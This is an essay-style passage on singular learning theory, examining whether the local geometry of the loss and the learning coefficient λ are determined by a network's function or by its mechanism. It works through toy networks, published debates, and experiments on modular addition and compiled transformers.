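- The local geometry of the loss supervenes on the function on the data.
- The local geometry supervenes on the mechanism.
- The mechanism supervenes on the local geometry.

For a fixed task, the loss value supervenes on the function, provided that the loss has no term that depends directly on the parameters. The geometry does not supervene on the function in general, as the examples below show. A difference in geometry proves a difference in mechanism only if geometry supervenes on mechanism, and whether it does depends on which changes to an implementation one permits. Matching geometry proves matching mechanism only if mechanism supervenes on geometry, which is false if two different mechanisms can have the same geometry.

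### The argument from behaviour alone

The case against loss geometry has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss depends only on the function on the data.
2. Two networks with different mechanisms can have the same function on the data.
3. Therefore the loss, and hence its geometry, cannot distinguish the two networks.

Both premises are true, but they show only that the two networks have the same loss, not that the loss has the same geometry around them. In the conclusion, "the loss" means both a number at one setting and a function over the whole parameter space. If F is the parameter-function map and ℓ is the rule that gives each function its loss, then L(θ) = ℓ(F(θ)), so F(A) = F(B) implies L(A) = L(B). But the geometry at A depends on F at the settings around A, and F may behave differently around B.

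Two parameter settings can compute the same function and still have different loss geometry, as a model with one parameter shows. Let f(x) = w²(w − 1)x, and let the target be zero for every input. The model computes the zero function at both w = 0 and w = 1, so the loss is zero at both. If w increases by 0.01, the model multiplies its input by about −0.0001 starting from w = 0, and by about 0.01 starting from w = 1. The squared error is therefore about 10,000 times larger near w = 1. The local learning coefficient λ is 1/4 at w = 0 and 1/2 at w = 1.

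The argument succeeds when a symmetry of the model maps one network to the other, as it does for any two irreducible parameter settings of a one-hidden-layer tanh network that compute the same function. If the inputs fill an interval, the function on the data determines the local geometry at these settings, up to a change of coordinates. In such networks, the argument can fail only at reducible settings, which have unused or duplicated units.

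Two networks that compute the same function can also have different loss gradients when neither is at a minimum. *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* (2026) proves this for a network that gains new features whose outgoing weights start at zero. Whatever these features compute, they do not change the function at first, but they do affect the next training step. Suppose a network outputs 0 on the inputs 1 and −1, and the correct outputs are 1 and −1. If the new feature is x, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to its outgoing weight is −2, and the network starts to learn. If the new feature is x², the contributions of the two examples cancel, so the gradient is 0 and the weight does not change.

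### A network with two outputs

A slightly larger example has two settings that compute the same function in recognisably different ways. Take a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. The hidden unit computes ax, and the outputs multiply this by b₁ and b₂:

f(x) = (b₁ax, b₂ax)

Suppose the correct output is (0, 0) for every input, and the inputs have unit mean square. The excess loss is then K = a²(b₁² + b₂²), which is zero exactly when a = 0 or b₁ = b₂ = 0. In the three-dimensional parameter space, the fibre of the zero function is therefore the plane a = 0 together with the line b₁ = b₂ = 0, which crosses the plane at the origin.

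Setting A has a = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and setting B has a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. Both networks output zero, but in A the hidden unit ignores the input, while in B it copies the input and neither output uses it. If someone forces the hidden unit to the value 1, A outputs (1, 0) and B still outputs (0, 0). Reading the hidden unit reveals the input in B but not in A. Under a coarse description both networks do nothing, but under a finer one they stop the signal in different places.

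Near A, b₁² + b₂² is close to 1, so the loss behaves like a², and this one squared direction gives λ = 1/2. Near B, a² is close to 1, so the loss behaves like b₁² + b₂², and these two squared directions give λ = 1. The near-optimal region is a thin slab around A and a thin cylinder around B. The volumes of these regions within a ball of radius 0.1 around each setting are approximately as follows.

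| Tolerated excess loss ε | Volume near A | Volume near B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 |

At the origin, where the plane and the line cross, λ is again 1/2. Substituting b₁ = u and b₂ = uv turns K into a²u²(1 + v²) and multiplies volumes by |u|, so the ratio is 1/2 for a and 1 for u. The smaller ratio is λ, and m = 1 because only a attains it.

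For a Bayesian learner, the odds of A's neighbourhood over B's grow as n^(1 − 1/2) = √n, which is a factor of 100 at n = 10,000 if we ignore the constants. The constants matter, though. With a flat prior, balls of radius 0.1 and a weight of exp(−nK) for each setting, the odds are about 9 to 1 at 10,000 examples and 89 to 1 at a million. With ten outputs instead of two, λ is still 1/2 at A but rises to 5 at B, so the odds grow as n^4.5.

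The odds keep growing with more data only if the right first output is exactly zero. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob objects that the theory's infinite-data formula requires an exact singularity, and that its errors at finite data can be very large in models with many parameters. Suppose the right first output in the two-output network is 0.01x instead of 0. The best settings then form a smooth curve with b₁a = 0.01 and b₂ = 0. This curve passes close to both A and B, and λ is 1 all along it. At 10,000 examples the odds are still about 9 to 1, but after a few million they level off near 100 to 1.

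A and B are two settings of one model, but Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, proves a more general result by letting the model vary. For any function that assigns nonzero probabilities to k possible answers on each of finitely many inputs, and any linear family of changes to the scores behind those probabilities, there is a model that computes the function at its centre and permits exactly those changes. The number of independent ways the predictions can vary can therefore be any whole number from zero to k − 1 times the number of inputs, and in these models λ is half the number of independent ways. For a given logic gate with four possible inputs and a yes-or-no answer, λ can be 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 or 2. Lžičař concludes that the function alone does not determine λ.

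### Behaviour of the neighbours

A sceptic about loss geometry can reasonably reply that the geometry around A still depends only on input-output behaviour, though of many networks instead of one. The geometry consists of the losses of A's neighbours, and each neighbour's loss depends only on that neighbour's outputs.

The reply is right that, for a fixed task, the germ supervenes on the functions that the neighbouring settings compute. But it gives up the original conclusion, because A and B have the same outputs and different neighbours. Which networks count as A's neighbours depends on A's weights and on how the architecture uses them, not on any network's outputs. Someone who could only feed inputs to A and record its answers could not work out λ. They would have to change the weights and see what happened. Neuroscientists do something similar when they infer how a brain works from the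 way behaviour changes after damage to its parts.

Bennett distinguishes local supervenience, which concerns the intrinsic features of a thing, from global supervenience, which also takes in its surroundings. The shapes on a dollar bill supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but being a dollar also depends on who printed the bill and where. The loss value is like the shapes, since the network's own function fixes it once the task is given. The local geometry is like being a dollar, since it also depends on the loss at nearby parameter settings.

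The sceptic is still right about two mechanisms whose differences never affect the loss of any nearby network, because the geometry is the same for both.

### Behavioural gradients

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, gives a way to calculate how the outputs of neighbouring networks vary. For each training input, Hebbar takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters, and calls it the behavioural gradient to distinguish it from the gradient of the loss. This is the direction in which changing the parameters alters that output fastest. A parameter change perpendicular to all the behavioural gradients leaves the output on every training input the same to first order.

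Suppose the network has N parameters and one output, and is trained on k examples. Each example usually removes one dimension from the set of parameter settings that give the same outputs, which leaves N − k. The set can have more dimensions if some behavioural gradients are linear combinations of others. At a minimum where the network fits every example exactly under squared error, the number of linearly independent behavioural gradients equals the number of independent directions in which the loss curves, and half of that number is a lower bound on λ.

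The network with two outputs has two gradients for each input x, one per output. In the order a, b₁, b₂, they are (b₁x, ax, 0) and (b₂x, 0, ax). At A they are (x, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so there is only one independent direction, however many inputs there are. At B they are (0, x, 0) and (0, 0, x), so there are two. Half the number of independent directions gives the correct λ at both points, 1/2 at A and 1 at B. At the origin all the gradients vanish and the count is zero, but λ is 1/2. The loss there rises through products of parameters, which behavioural gradients don't capture.

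Hebbar uses the gradients to argue that networks have flat minima when they discard information. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their behavioural gradients are identical for all parameters after that layer. The gradients can differ only in the earlier parameters, so they are more likely to be linearly dependent. Hebbar expects this effect to be stronger when the network discards the information early. A and B fit this pattern, since A discards the input at the hidden unit and has a flatter minimum than B, which keeps the input until the outputs.

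The result reverses if the network is turned around, so that the hidden unit adds up ten independent inputs with weights a₁ to a₁₀ and a single output multiplies the sum by b. Setting all ten a's to zero discards everything early and gives ten independent gradients, so λ = 5. Setting only b to zero discards everything late and gives one independent gradient, so λ = 1/2. Discarding information early makes dependent gradients more likely in some architectures but does not guarantee them. In both networks, λ depends on how many weights must stay at zero to block the signal.

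Hebbar's own experiments also gave the idea limited support. In networks with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, the dimension of the solution set was a poor predictor of which solution training would find. In a later update, Hebbar reported that networks with more surplus parameters were less likely to reach the flatter solutions, perhaps because less flat ones were more common. In the comments, Spencer Becker-Kahn noted that the result about dimensions is a standard theorem of differential geometry, and that "information loss" might only be another name for dependent gradients. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was preliminary to the main point, the connection with information loss. That connection is a useful heuristic, but the network with ten inputs shows that it does not always hold.

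### Functions as macrostates

Erdil (2023), in *My impression of singular learning theory*, proposes a simplified version of the theory in which complexity is a property of the function alone. In thermodynamics, a microstate of a gas specifies every molecule, while a macrostate specifies only overall quantities such as pressure, which many microstates share. Erdil treats parameter settings as microstates and functions as macrostates. Computers store parameters with finite precision, so one can count the settings that compute a function, and the fewer there are, the more complex the function is. Erdil argues that noisy gradient descent settles into a distribution in which the probability of a function depends only on its loss and this complexity.

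On this account, two settings that compute the same function have the same loss and the same complexity. A commenter objected with the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x and a target of zero, which has the same cross-shaped minimum as Levine's example. Erdil's account treats every setting on the cross alike, whereas singular learning theory favours the point where the axes cross. The commenter concluded that Erdil's post explains which function is likely, and singular learning theory which parameter.

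Erdil answered that one should also round off the functions before counting. Suppose that the parameters are multiples of 0.001, and that any product θ₁θ₂ of size 0.01 or less counts as zero. Then 21 values of θ₁ give the zero function when θ₂ = 1, and 201 do when θ₂ = 0.1. Near-optimal settings are therefore more crowded near the crossing, as the theory implies. Erdil also claimed that a disc around the crossing, with a radius of about the square root of the rounding threshold, accounts for almost all of the settings in the limit, but this overstates the disc's share. With a fine grid, and parameters between −1 and 1, the disc contains about 14% of them at a threshold of 0.01, and less at smaller thresholds. The share of settings with both parameters within 0.1 of the crossing does grow as the threshold shrinks, but slowly, from about 55% at 10⁻⁴ to 76% at 10⁻⁸.

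Rounding recovers the geometry by counting the neighbours of each setting separately, whereas the complexity of the zero function is a single total for the whole cross. Erdil accepted that the original post did not contain this information but asked why anyone would need to know which setting is likely to understand how networks generalise. The question is fair for settings that compute the same function on every input, since they give the same answer to any new input. But the choice among settings matters for telling mechanisms apart, and the total for the zero function in the two-output network combines the settings near A with those near B.

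### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) also relies on the gap between function and geometry, but uses it to argue that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise well from small amounts of data. Skalse argues that how a Bayesian learner generalises depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, and that singular learning theory abstracts away from both. Whether a parameter setting with low λ computes a simple function depends on how the model's designer arranged the parameters.

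Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree up to four. In the corrected version, the constant term is a product of five parameters, the coefficient of x is a product of four, and so on down to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a single parameter. The only training point is (1, 1), which the constant 1 and x⁴ both fit. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower λ even though the constant is intuitively simpler.

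The arithmetic does not quite support this. On the one training point, λ is 1/2 for both functions. If the data include enough inputs to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for both. The functions differ only in their multiplicity at the most degenerate settings, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant.

The example works if the model instead computes u³ + wx² and the data again determine the polynomial. If the correct function is the constant 1, then u = 1 and w = 0, and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If it is x², then u = 0 and w = 1, and the loss behaves like u⁶ in one direction, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The simpler function has the higher λ, as Skalse wanted.

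Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, accepted the general point in the comments. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting within a particular model, not the complexity of the function itself. We can measure this difficulty in bits. Each time the tolerated excess loss halves, the near-optimal volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying a near-optimal setting takes λ more bits. In the two-output network, each halving adds half a bit near A and one bit near B, although the function is the same.

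Murfet also thought that the theory came close to explaining how models with surplus parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was the criticism, and added that λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, although the theory's mathematics doesn't establish this. λ can still be used to compare two settings with the same function, since neither Skalse's nor Murfet's position requires that the function determine λ.

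Jesse Hoogland objected that the polynomial model has only symmetries that hold across the whole parameter space, whereas neural networks also have local ones. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears from the graph, and the hidden bend can move along the line without changing the function until it meets the next bend. Hoogland expects simpler functions to have more of this local freedom, and expects elements of algorithms, such as conditional statements and loops, to leave traces in the geometry. Skalse replied that one can choose a parameterisation in which this is false. But a single artificial model cannot refute Hoogland's claim, because he offered it as a conjecture about neural networks.

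Hoogland also suggested that the loss landscape might contain all the information that matters. Skalse at first conceded that, with unlimited data, the landscape determines the parameter-function map on the data distribution, but later retracted this. Two models with one parameter each show why. One outputs wx and the other outputs w, and the input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the target is always zero, both models have loss w², although they compute different functions except at w = 0. If the target is x instead, the first model's loss is (w − 1)² and the second's is w² + 1.

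## How the geometry depends on which changes are allowed

Settings A and B of the two-output network compute the same function by different mechanisms, and λ is 1/2 at A and 1 at B. Cases like this fit the claim that the local geometry supervenes on the mechanism, meaning that two networks can differ in geometry only if they also differ in mechanism. The claim needs a condition, which two mathematicians whose work connects geometry with mechanism have stated most clearly.

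### One program on two simulators

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a written copy of its rules, called its code. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread entries of the code with some probability. These probabilities can vary smoothly, so the codes become points in a continuous parameter space with a loss. The local geometry at an error-free code depends on which patterns of misreading ("error syndromes") make the output wrong.

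In an appendix, they write that there is "no question of this geometry being canonically associated" with the machine, because different universal machines give different geometries. Their example is a universal machine that checks whether the code contains a certain part and, if so, skips that part of the computation and takes the answer from its own table. The structure of the skipped part then has no effect on the geometry.

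Two simulators can give the same code different values of λ, even when its correct outputs are the same on both. Suppose that misreading entry 1 of a code spoils the output on half of the inputs, that misreading entry 2 spoils it on the other half, and that the probabilities of misreading them are w₁ and w₂. By Murfet and Troiani's formula for the second derivatives, the loss behaves like w₁² + w₂², so λ = 1. If the simulator instead answers the second half of the inputs from its own table and never reads entry 2, the loss behaves like w₁², so λ = 1/2.

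The geometry might also depend on choices other than the simulator. Murfet and Troiani use linear logic, a formal system, to work out how errors spread through a run, and a different translation into linear logic might change the result. The number of steps after which they stop the run might also matter, because a misreading can keep a machine running when it would otherwise halt. They claim to have built a structure-preserving map from programs to geometry, but they don't claim it is the only one.

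Murfet and Troiani also compare the situation with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine too, but changing the machine alters it by at most a constant. They know of no such theorem for the geometry, and say it is unclear what one could hope to prove.

In their view, a machine's internal structure belongs to the process that executes its rules, not to the rules themselves. The mechanism of a running program then includes the simulator, so the same program run on two different simulators has two mechanisms, and the supervenience claim still holds. A neural network has a similar division, with the weights as the code and the architecture as the simulator.

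### Implementation charts

Lžičař starts with a finite set of inputs and fixes a nonzero probability for every possible answer to each one. A network computes such probabilities from its logits, the scores it gives the answers. Adding the same constant to all the logits for one input doesn't change the probabilities, so with k possible answers, only k − 1 differences between logits matter for each input.

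An implementation chart is a smooth map from coordinates u to the logits, with u = 0 giving the fixed probabilities. The chart specifies which small changes an implementation permits. For example, a convolutional network applies one small filter at every position in an image. One chart allows only changes that are the same at every position, and another allows the copy at each position to change separately. Both charts give the same predictions at u = 0.

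The loss on a chart is the average KL divergence, which measures how much worse the changed probabilities predict the answers than the fixed ones do. Calculating its curvature takes two steps:

1. If the logits for one input change by a small amount v, which can differ from answer to answer, the divergence is about half the variance of v under the fixed probabilities. The variance is zero only if v is the same for every answer, which is the change that has no effect.
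2. To first order, a change u in the coordinates changes the logits by Au, where A is the matrix of derivatives of the chart at u = 0. The loss is therefore about ½uᵀAᵀFAu, where F is the matrix that computes the average variance over all inputs.

The matrix AᵀFA is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Statisticians call F the Fisher information and AᵀFA its pullback, and Lžičař presents the formula as a classical result. Since F gives a positive value to every real change in the predictions, the rank of the Hessian is the number of independent ways the chart lets the predictions change, which Lžičař calls the active dimension. If the coordinates are a network's weights, the active dimension equals the number of independent behavioural gradients.

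λ is half the active dimension if the remaining directions have no effect, and larger if they affect the loss at higher order. The losses u² + s⁴ and u² + s⁶ both have active dimension 1, but λ is 3/4 for one and 2/3 for the other.

Lžičař's result that one function can have any rank follows almost immediately because the chart can be chosen freely. The result gives no reason to think that training produces implementations of every rank.

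### Counting the changes in modular addition

Lžičař's main example is the addition of a and b modulo p. He gives the right answer a high probability and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. One implementation stores a separate list of logits for each of the p² pairs. Each list has p − 1 differences that matter, so there are p²(p − 1) independent changes. Another stores a single list of p numbers and uses the number at position y − a − b modulo p as the logit of answer y for the pair (a, b). This second implementation has an active dimension of p − 1.

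For p = 5 the lookup table has 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes and the shared rule has 4. Both give the same probabilities, but λ is 50 for the table and 2 for the rule. If these probabilities were correct, a Bayesian learner's odds in favour of the rule over the table would eventually grow as n⁴⁸.

The general theorem covers any implementation that shares its numbers according to a symmetry. In modular addition, a shift changes a triple (a, b, y) by adding s to a, t to b and s + t to y. This leaves y − a − b unchanged, so the shared rule uses the same number for the original and shifted triples. An orbit is a set of items that shifts carry into one another. For p = 5, the 125 triples form five orbits, each containing 25 triples, one for each of the 25 shifts. The 25 input pairs form a single orbit because a shift can carry any pair to any other.

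The shared rule has one adjustable number for each orbit of input-answer triples. For each orbit of inputs, one combination of these numbers only adds the same constant to all the logits, which has no effect. The active dimension is therefore the number of orbits of triples minus the number of orbits of inputs, here 5 − 1 = 4. The formula also applies to implementations between the two extremes, such as storing a list for each unordered pair, since a + b = b + a, or computing the sum first and looking up a list for each of its five values.

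| Implementation for p = 5 | Input-answer orbits | Input orbits | Active dimension | λ | Pairs affected by changing one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list for each ordered pair | 125 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| One list for each unordered pair | 75 | 15 | 60 | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| One list for each value of the sum | 25 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| One list for everything | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 25 |

The last column shows results from the kind of damage test that distinguished the two adding machines. In these implementations, when the machine shares its numbers more widely, one fault affects more answers and λ is lower.

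### The reparametrisation objection

An older dispute about loss geometry makes it natural to suspect that these numbers are artefacts of how someone wrote the model down. Many researchers had proposed that networks in flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, generalise better than networks in sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that common measures of flatness can change without any change in the function. They rescaled a whole layer of a ReLU network at once. Three measures fail in different ways:

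- The volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its lowest value is infinite for every minimum whose weight matrices are not zero, because the region extends along the whole curve of rescaled settings. By this measure all such minima are equally flat.
- Rescaling can make the largest curvature as large as one likes, and in deeper networks it can do so for many curvatures at once.
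- The highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum can be made large by shrinking the incoming weights until their total size is ε. The ball then contains a setting where they are all zero and the network's output is constant, so the highest loss is at least that of the best constant function.

Dinh and colleagues also considered replacing the parameters θ with new ones η, where θ = g(η). At a minimum of the loss, the new Hessian is GᵀHG, where H is the old Hessian and G is the matrix of derivatives of g. By choosing g, they could make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. They concluded that flatness means little unless one first specifies the parametrisation.

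*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) replies that it was a mistake to compare the two versions in one common space, since any measure of flatness should be relative to its own parameter space. On this view, flatness is still a property of a minimum in a given parameter space, but its raw values can't be compared across parametrisations. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that models in both sharp and flat minima could generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

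The active dimension avoids the objection because GᵀHG has the same rank as H whenever G is invertible. λ is also unaffected by the same changes, so *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proposes it as a new notion of flatness. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) points out that λ has this property only because it describes a limit. The volume at any particular tolerance does change.

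In the modular addition example, the largest curvature and λ rank the two mechanisms in opposite orders. Suppose the softened answers for p = 5 give the right answer a probability of 83% and each wrong one about 4%. With the stored numbers as coordinates, the largest curvature is 0.173 for the shared rule and 0.0069 for the lookup table, because each number in the table affects only one pair in 25. The shared rule's minimum is therefore 25 times as sharp, although its λ is 25 times lower. The sum of all the curvatures is about 0.30 for both.

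Lžičař proves that the active dimension also stays the same when a change of coordinates adds parameters, as long as the new coordinates can produce every small change in the old ones to first order. For example, one can add a parameter that does nothing, or store the shared list as the sum of two lists. The second change takes the shared rule from five parameters to ten, but the active dimension is still 4 and λ is still 2. The map w = u³ fails the condition at zero because its derivative there is zero.

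A wider family of permitted changes does alter the active dimension. When the lookup table for p = 5 is filled in using the shared rule, the active dimension is 100 if any number in the table can change by itself, and 4 if the numbers can change only in ways consistent with the rule. The table contains the same numbers in both cases, but no change of coordinates turns one family into the other, because the wider family contains networks that the narrower one lacks. This differs from Dinh and colleagues' objection, which concerned different descriptions of a single family of networks. Lžičař regards the choice between the two families as a choice of which question to ask.

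### Letting every weight change

One way to avoid choosing which changes to allow is to fix the architecture and let every weight change freely. Does the mechanism then determine the geometry?

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, give an example with one input, two hidden units and a ReLU at the output. Here are two of its settings, which I will label C and D:

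C: ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1)

D: ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2))

C and D both compute ReLU(x + 1). In C, one hidden unit handles the positive inputs and the other handles the negative ones. In D, one unit alone determines the output. The other is active only for inputs below −2, where its contribution is negative and the output ReLU removes it.

Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension as the number of independent ways the function can vary when the weights change slightly. It is 2 at D and at least 4 at C, because at C the slope and height of the line can vary separately on each side of zero. The architecture has seven parameters but allows at most five independent variations, since each hidden unit has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that all deep ReLU architectures of width at least two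 can reach the corresponding maximum. With squared error and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3, λ is 2 at C and 1 at D. The network divides the computation differently at C and D, so the two points are consistent with the supervenience claim.

Idle parts are a harder case for the claim. Suppose a network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, and one of its two hidden units computes the correct function, a straight line, on its own. The spare unit can be idle in two ways. It might compute ReLU(x − 2), which is zero on all the inputs, with an outgoing weight of 1. Small changes to its weights then have no effect. Or it might compute ReLU(x − 0.5) with an outgoing weight of 0. A small change to the outgoing weight then bends the line at 0.5, and the working unit cannot compensate, so λ is 1/2 higher than in the first case.

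If a mechanism consists only of the parts and operations that produce the outputs, the spare unit is not part of either network's mechanism. The two networks then have the same mechanism but different geometry, so the supervenience claim is false. If a mechanism includes every unit, whether or not it contributes to the outputs, the two mechanisms differ and the example does not refute the claim. So even with a fixed architecture, λ depends partly on components that currently do nothing but could affect the outputs after a small change.

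### Trained networks and the random control

Lžičař measured active dimensions in two small trained networks. One was an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, which received a and b and produced p logits. The other had the shared rule built in, because it received only y − a − b and used the same weights for every combination. Both learned the softened answers on all p² pairs, with no held-out test set, and chose the right answer for every pair. He then computed the rank for the ordinary network with all its weights free, and again after projecting the changes in its logits onto those that the shared rule permits.

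| p | Ordinary network, all weights free | Ordinary network, projected onto shared changes | Network with the rule built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 294 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 1,210 | 10 | 10 |

The ranks match the theory exactly. They were the same for every random starting point he tried (three each for p = 5 and 7, two for p = 11) and for three thresholds for counting a direction as non-zero.

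For p = 5 and 7, Lžičař also measured the networks at their random starting weights and found the same ranks. As he concludes, the table therefore confirms that one can measure the active dimension of a real network, but it is not evidence that the ordinary network learned a shared rule. For p = 5, the projected rank can't exceed 4 because he projected onto a four-dimensional space.

The rank of 100 has a similar explanation. Grigsby and colleagues note that, on a finite set of inputs, the rank cannot exceed the number of outputs times the number of inputs. Here that limit is 4 × 25 = 100, because adding the same constant to every output has no effect. The ordinary network for p = 5 has 5,189 parameters, far more than it needs to reach this limit. If the network fits the answers exactly and its rank is 100, then λ = 50 whether it learned a rule or memorised the pairs.

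Networks seldom share numbers exactly, and the slightest departure from exact sharing can raise the rank. Lžičař therefore looks at the sizes of the curvatures, and he proves that small departures leave only small curvatures outside the shared directions. In one test with p = 7, he added a weak correction that broke the sharing. The sixth-largest curvature was 0.15 and the seventh was 0.000014, a gap that shows about six directions matter. But the sizes of curvatures depend on the scale of the coordinates, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies again. Lžičař keeps the coordinates fixed and limits his claims to them.

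### Compiled transformers

A second experiment tests whether a chart can be right or wrong about a particular network. Since no one knows for certain how a trained network works, Lžičař used transformers that the compiler Tracr had built from known programs. These programs are written in RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer.

The task was to detect, at each position in a sequence of a's and b's, whether the previous token was a and the current one b. One program tested both conditions jointly, while the other tested them separately and combined the results. The two programs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four tokens.

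The layers of a transformer pass information as vectors, and the compiler's records give the directions in which each intermediate result is stored. For four intermediate computations, Lžičař considered the chart that separately strengthens or weakens the signal along each of the compiler's pair of directions. He compared it with the charts for every incorrect pair of named directions and for 500 random pairs.

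To score a chart, he removed the signal along the compiler's pair entirely and recorded how the logits changed. This changed the output at 17 of the 98 positions, which is also the number of positions where the rule holds. He then tried to reproduce the change using only the small changes that each chart permits, fitting the coefficients on three quarters of the sequences and testing on the rest. A residual of 0 means a perfect prediction, and 1 means a prediction no better than predicting no change.

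| Intermediate computation | Compiler's pair | Best incorrect named pair | Best of 500 random pairs | Median random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint program: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.057 | 0.601 |
| Separate program: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.030 | 0.606 |
| Separate program: current token is b | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.674 | 0.058 | 0.674 |
| Separate program: previous token is a | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.691 | 0.009 | 0.586 |

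The compiler's chart clearly fits best, but the test favours it because the response to be explained came from removing the compiler's own directions. The result still shows that tiny changes along these directions predict the effect of removing them completely, which is not guaranteed in a network with nonlinear layers. Some random pairs also fit well. Even the largest of the four best random residuals, 0.058, leaves only about 0.3% of the squared response unexplained. In these networks the correct pair is easy to distinguish because its residual is zero to within rounding error. In a trained network, where no chart is likely to fit perfectly, a lucky random pair might look as good as the right one.

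At the computation that produces the final output, all 500 random pairs of directions did as well as the compiler's pair in both programs. This is probably because the component writes only two different vectors, one for yes and one for no, and two adjustable gains along almost any two directions can reproduce any response that takes only two values. As a second control, Lžičař tried a wider family of changes that could mix the two directions freely. In three of the four intermediate computations, at least 99.8% of the random pairs then tied with the compiler's. The compiler's pair still stood out in the fourth, which tests whether the current token is b. The comparison therefore works only if few enough changes are allowed.

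### True or trivial?

The supervenience claim holds if the permitted changes count as part of the mechanism. Some philosophers have independent reasons for including them. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, argues that a mechanism's parts must be modular, meaning that it is possible in principle to change how one part behaves without changing the others. *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) quotes his fuller condition, which also requires a model of a mechanism to let us see how the output would vary if the components changed. On this account, a description of a mechanism must include which parts can change independently, as well as what each part does. The clock-and-pizza dispute was partly about the same point.

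If the mechanism includes the allowed changes, the claim must be true, because two implementations with the same chart have the same geometry. For a fixed task, the chart determines the logits at each setting of the coordinates, and the logits determine the loss. This looks trivial, since the mechanism then includes everything needed to calculate the geometry. Explaining a difference in geometry by a difference in mechanism may then only restate it.

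The geometry can still test claims about mechanism, because one can have evidence for a chart before looking at the geometry. For a machine that adds first and then looks up the sum, the orbit formula predicts an active dimension of 20 using only a description of what the machine shares, and a measurement could contradict that prediction. The incorrect named pairs in the compiled transformers were also testable hypotheses about where the network stored its results, and they failed. Lžičař says that a chart needs support from the architecture, a compiler or interventions, and he doesn't claim that his method can find one from a network's predictions.

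The harder problem is deciding which changes a given network permits. Woodward's requirement suggests looking at what one can change independently. In a lookup table filled in from the shared rule, one can change every number separately, so it is still a lookup table. In a convolutional network that stores its filter once, a change to the filter applies everywhere, so the sharing is real. These verdicts are sensible, but one can also change each weight of an ordinary trained network separately. By this standard, Lžičař's network for p = 5 has rank 100 even if training has led it to add by a rule. The mechanism an interpretability researcher hopes to find would appear only on a narrower chart, and choosing that chart would require knowing a good deal about the mechanism.

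If two settings of the weights in one architecture have different λ, and all weights are free to change in both, then some part of the network responds differently to changes in its weights, though the network may not be using that part. We can't conclude this when the architectures differ. If λ differs between a network with constant attention and one with ordinary attention, the cause could be the different procedures they use or just the difference in which weights can change.

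## Different mechanisms with the same geometry

If the mechanism supervenes on the local geometry, then two settings with different mechanisms must have different germs. This claim is false for several unrelated reasons. Some of the failures matter less than others, either because it is doubtful that the mechanisms differ by the criteria philosophers have proposed, or because a better measurement, using other data or the full germ instead of λ, would separate them.

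### Symmetries of the model

In the linear network with two outputs, λ differed between a setting that blocks the signal before the hidden unit and one that blocks it afterwards. This difference disappears if the network has only one output. The model is then f(x) = bax, and if the correct output is always zero, the excess loss is a²b². The setting a = 0, b = 1 blocks the signal before the hidden unit, and a = 1, b = 0 blocks it after. Swapping a and b leaves the model's output unchanged and turns one setting into the other, so λ has the same value at both, which is 1/2.

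A symmetry preserves the function computed at every parameter setting, so it maps the loss landscape around one setting onto the landscape around the other, whatever the data and the measure of error. Adding new inputs therefore does not help distinguish the two mechanisms, and neither does examining the full germ of the loss (its behavior arbitrarily close to a setting). A symmetry can change only quantities that depend on the scale of the coordinates, such as the size of a curvature. Exchanging a and b preserves distances, so these quantities also agree here.

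The two mechanisms seem to differ. Forcing the hidden unit to 1 makes the network output 1 if the signal is blocked early and 0 if it is blocked late. Renaming the parts does not remove this difference, because the hidden unit always sits between the input and the output. Anyone who counted the two-output settings as different mechanisms should therefore count these as different too. λ distinguished the two-output settings because blocking the signal late required two zero weights and blocking it early required one. With one output, each requires one zero weight, so λ is the same for both.

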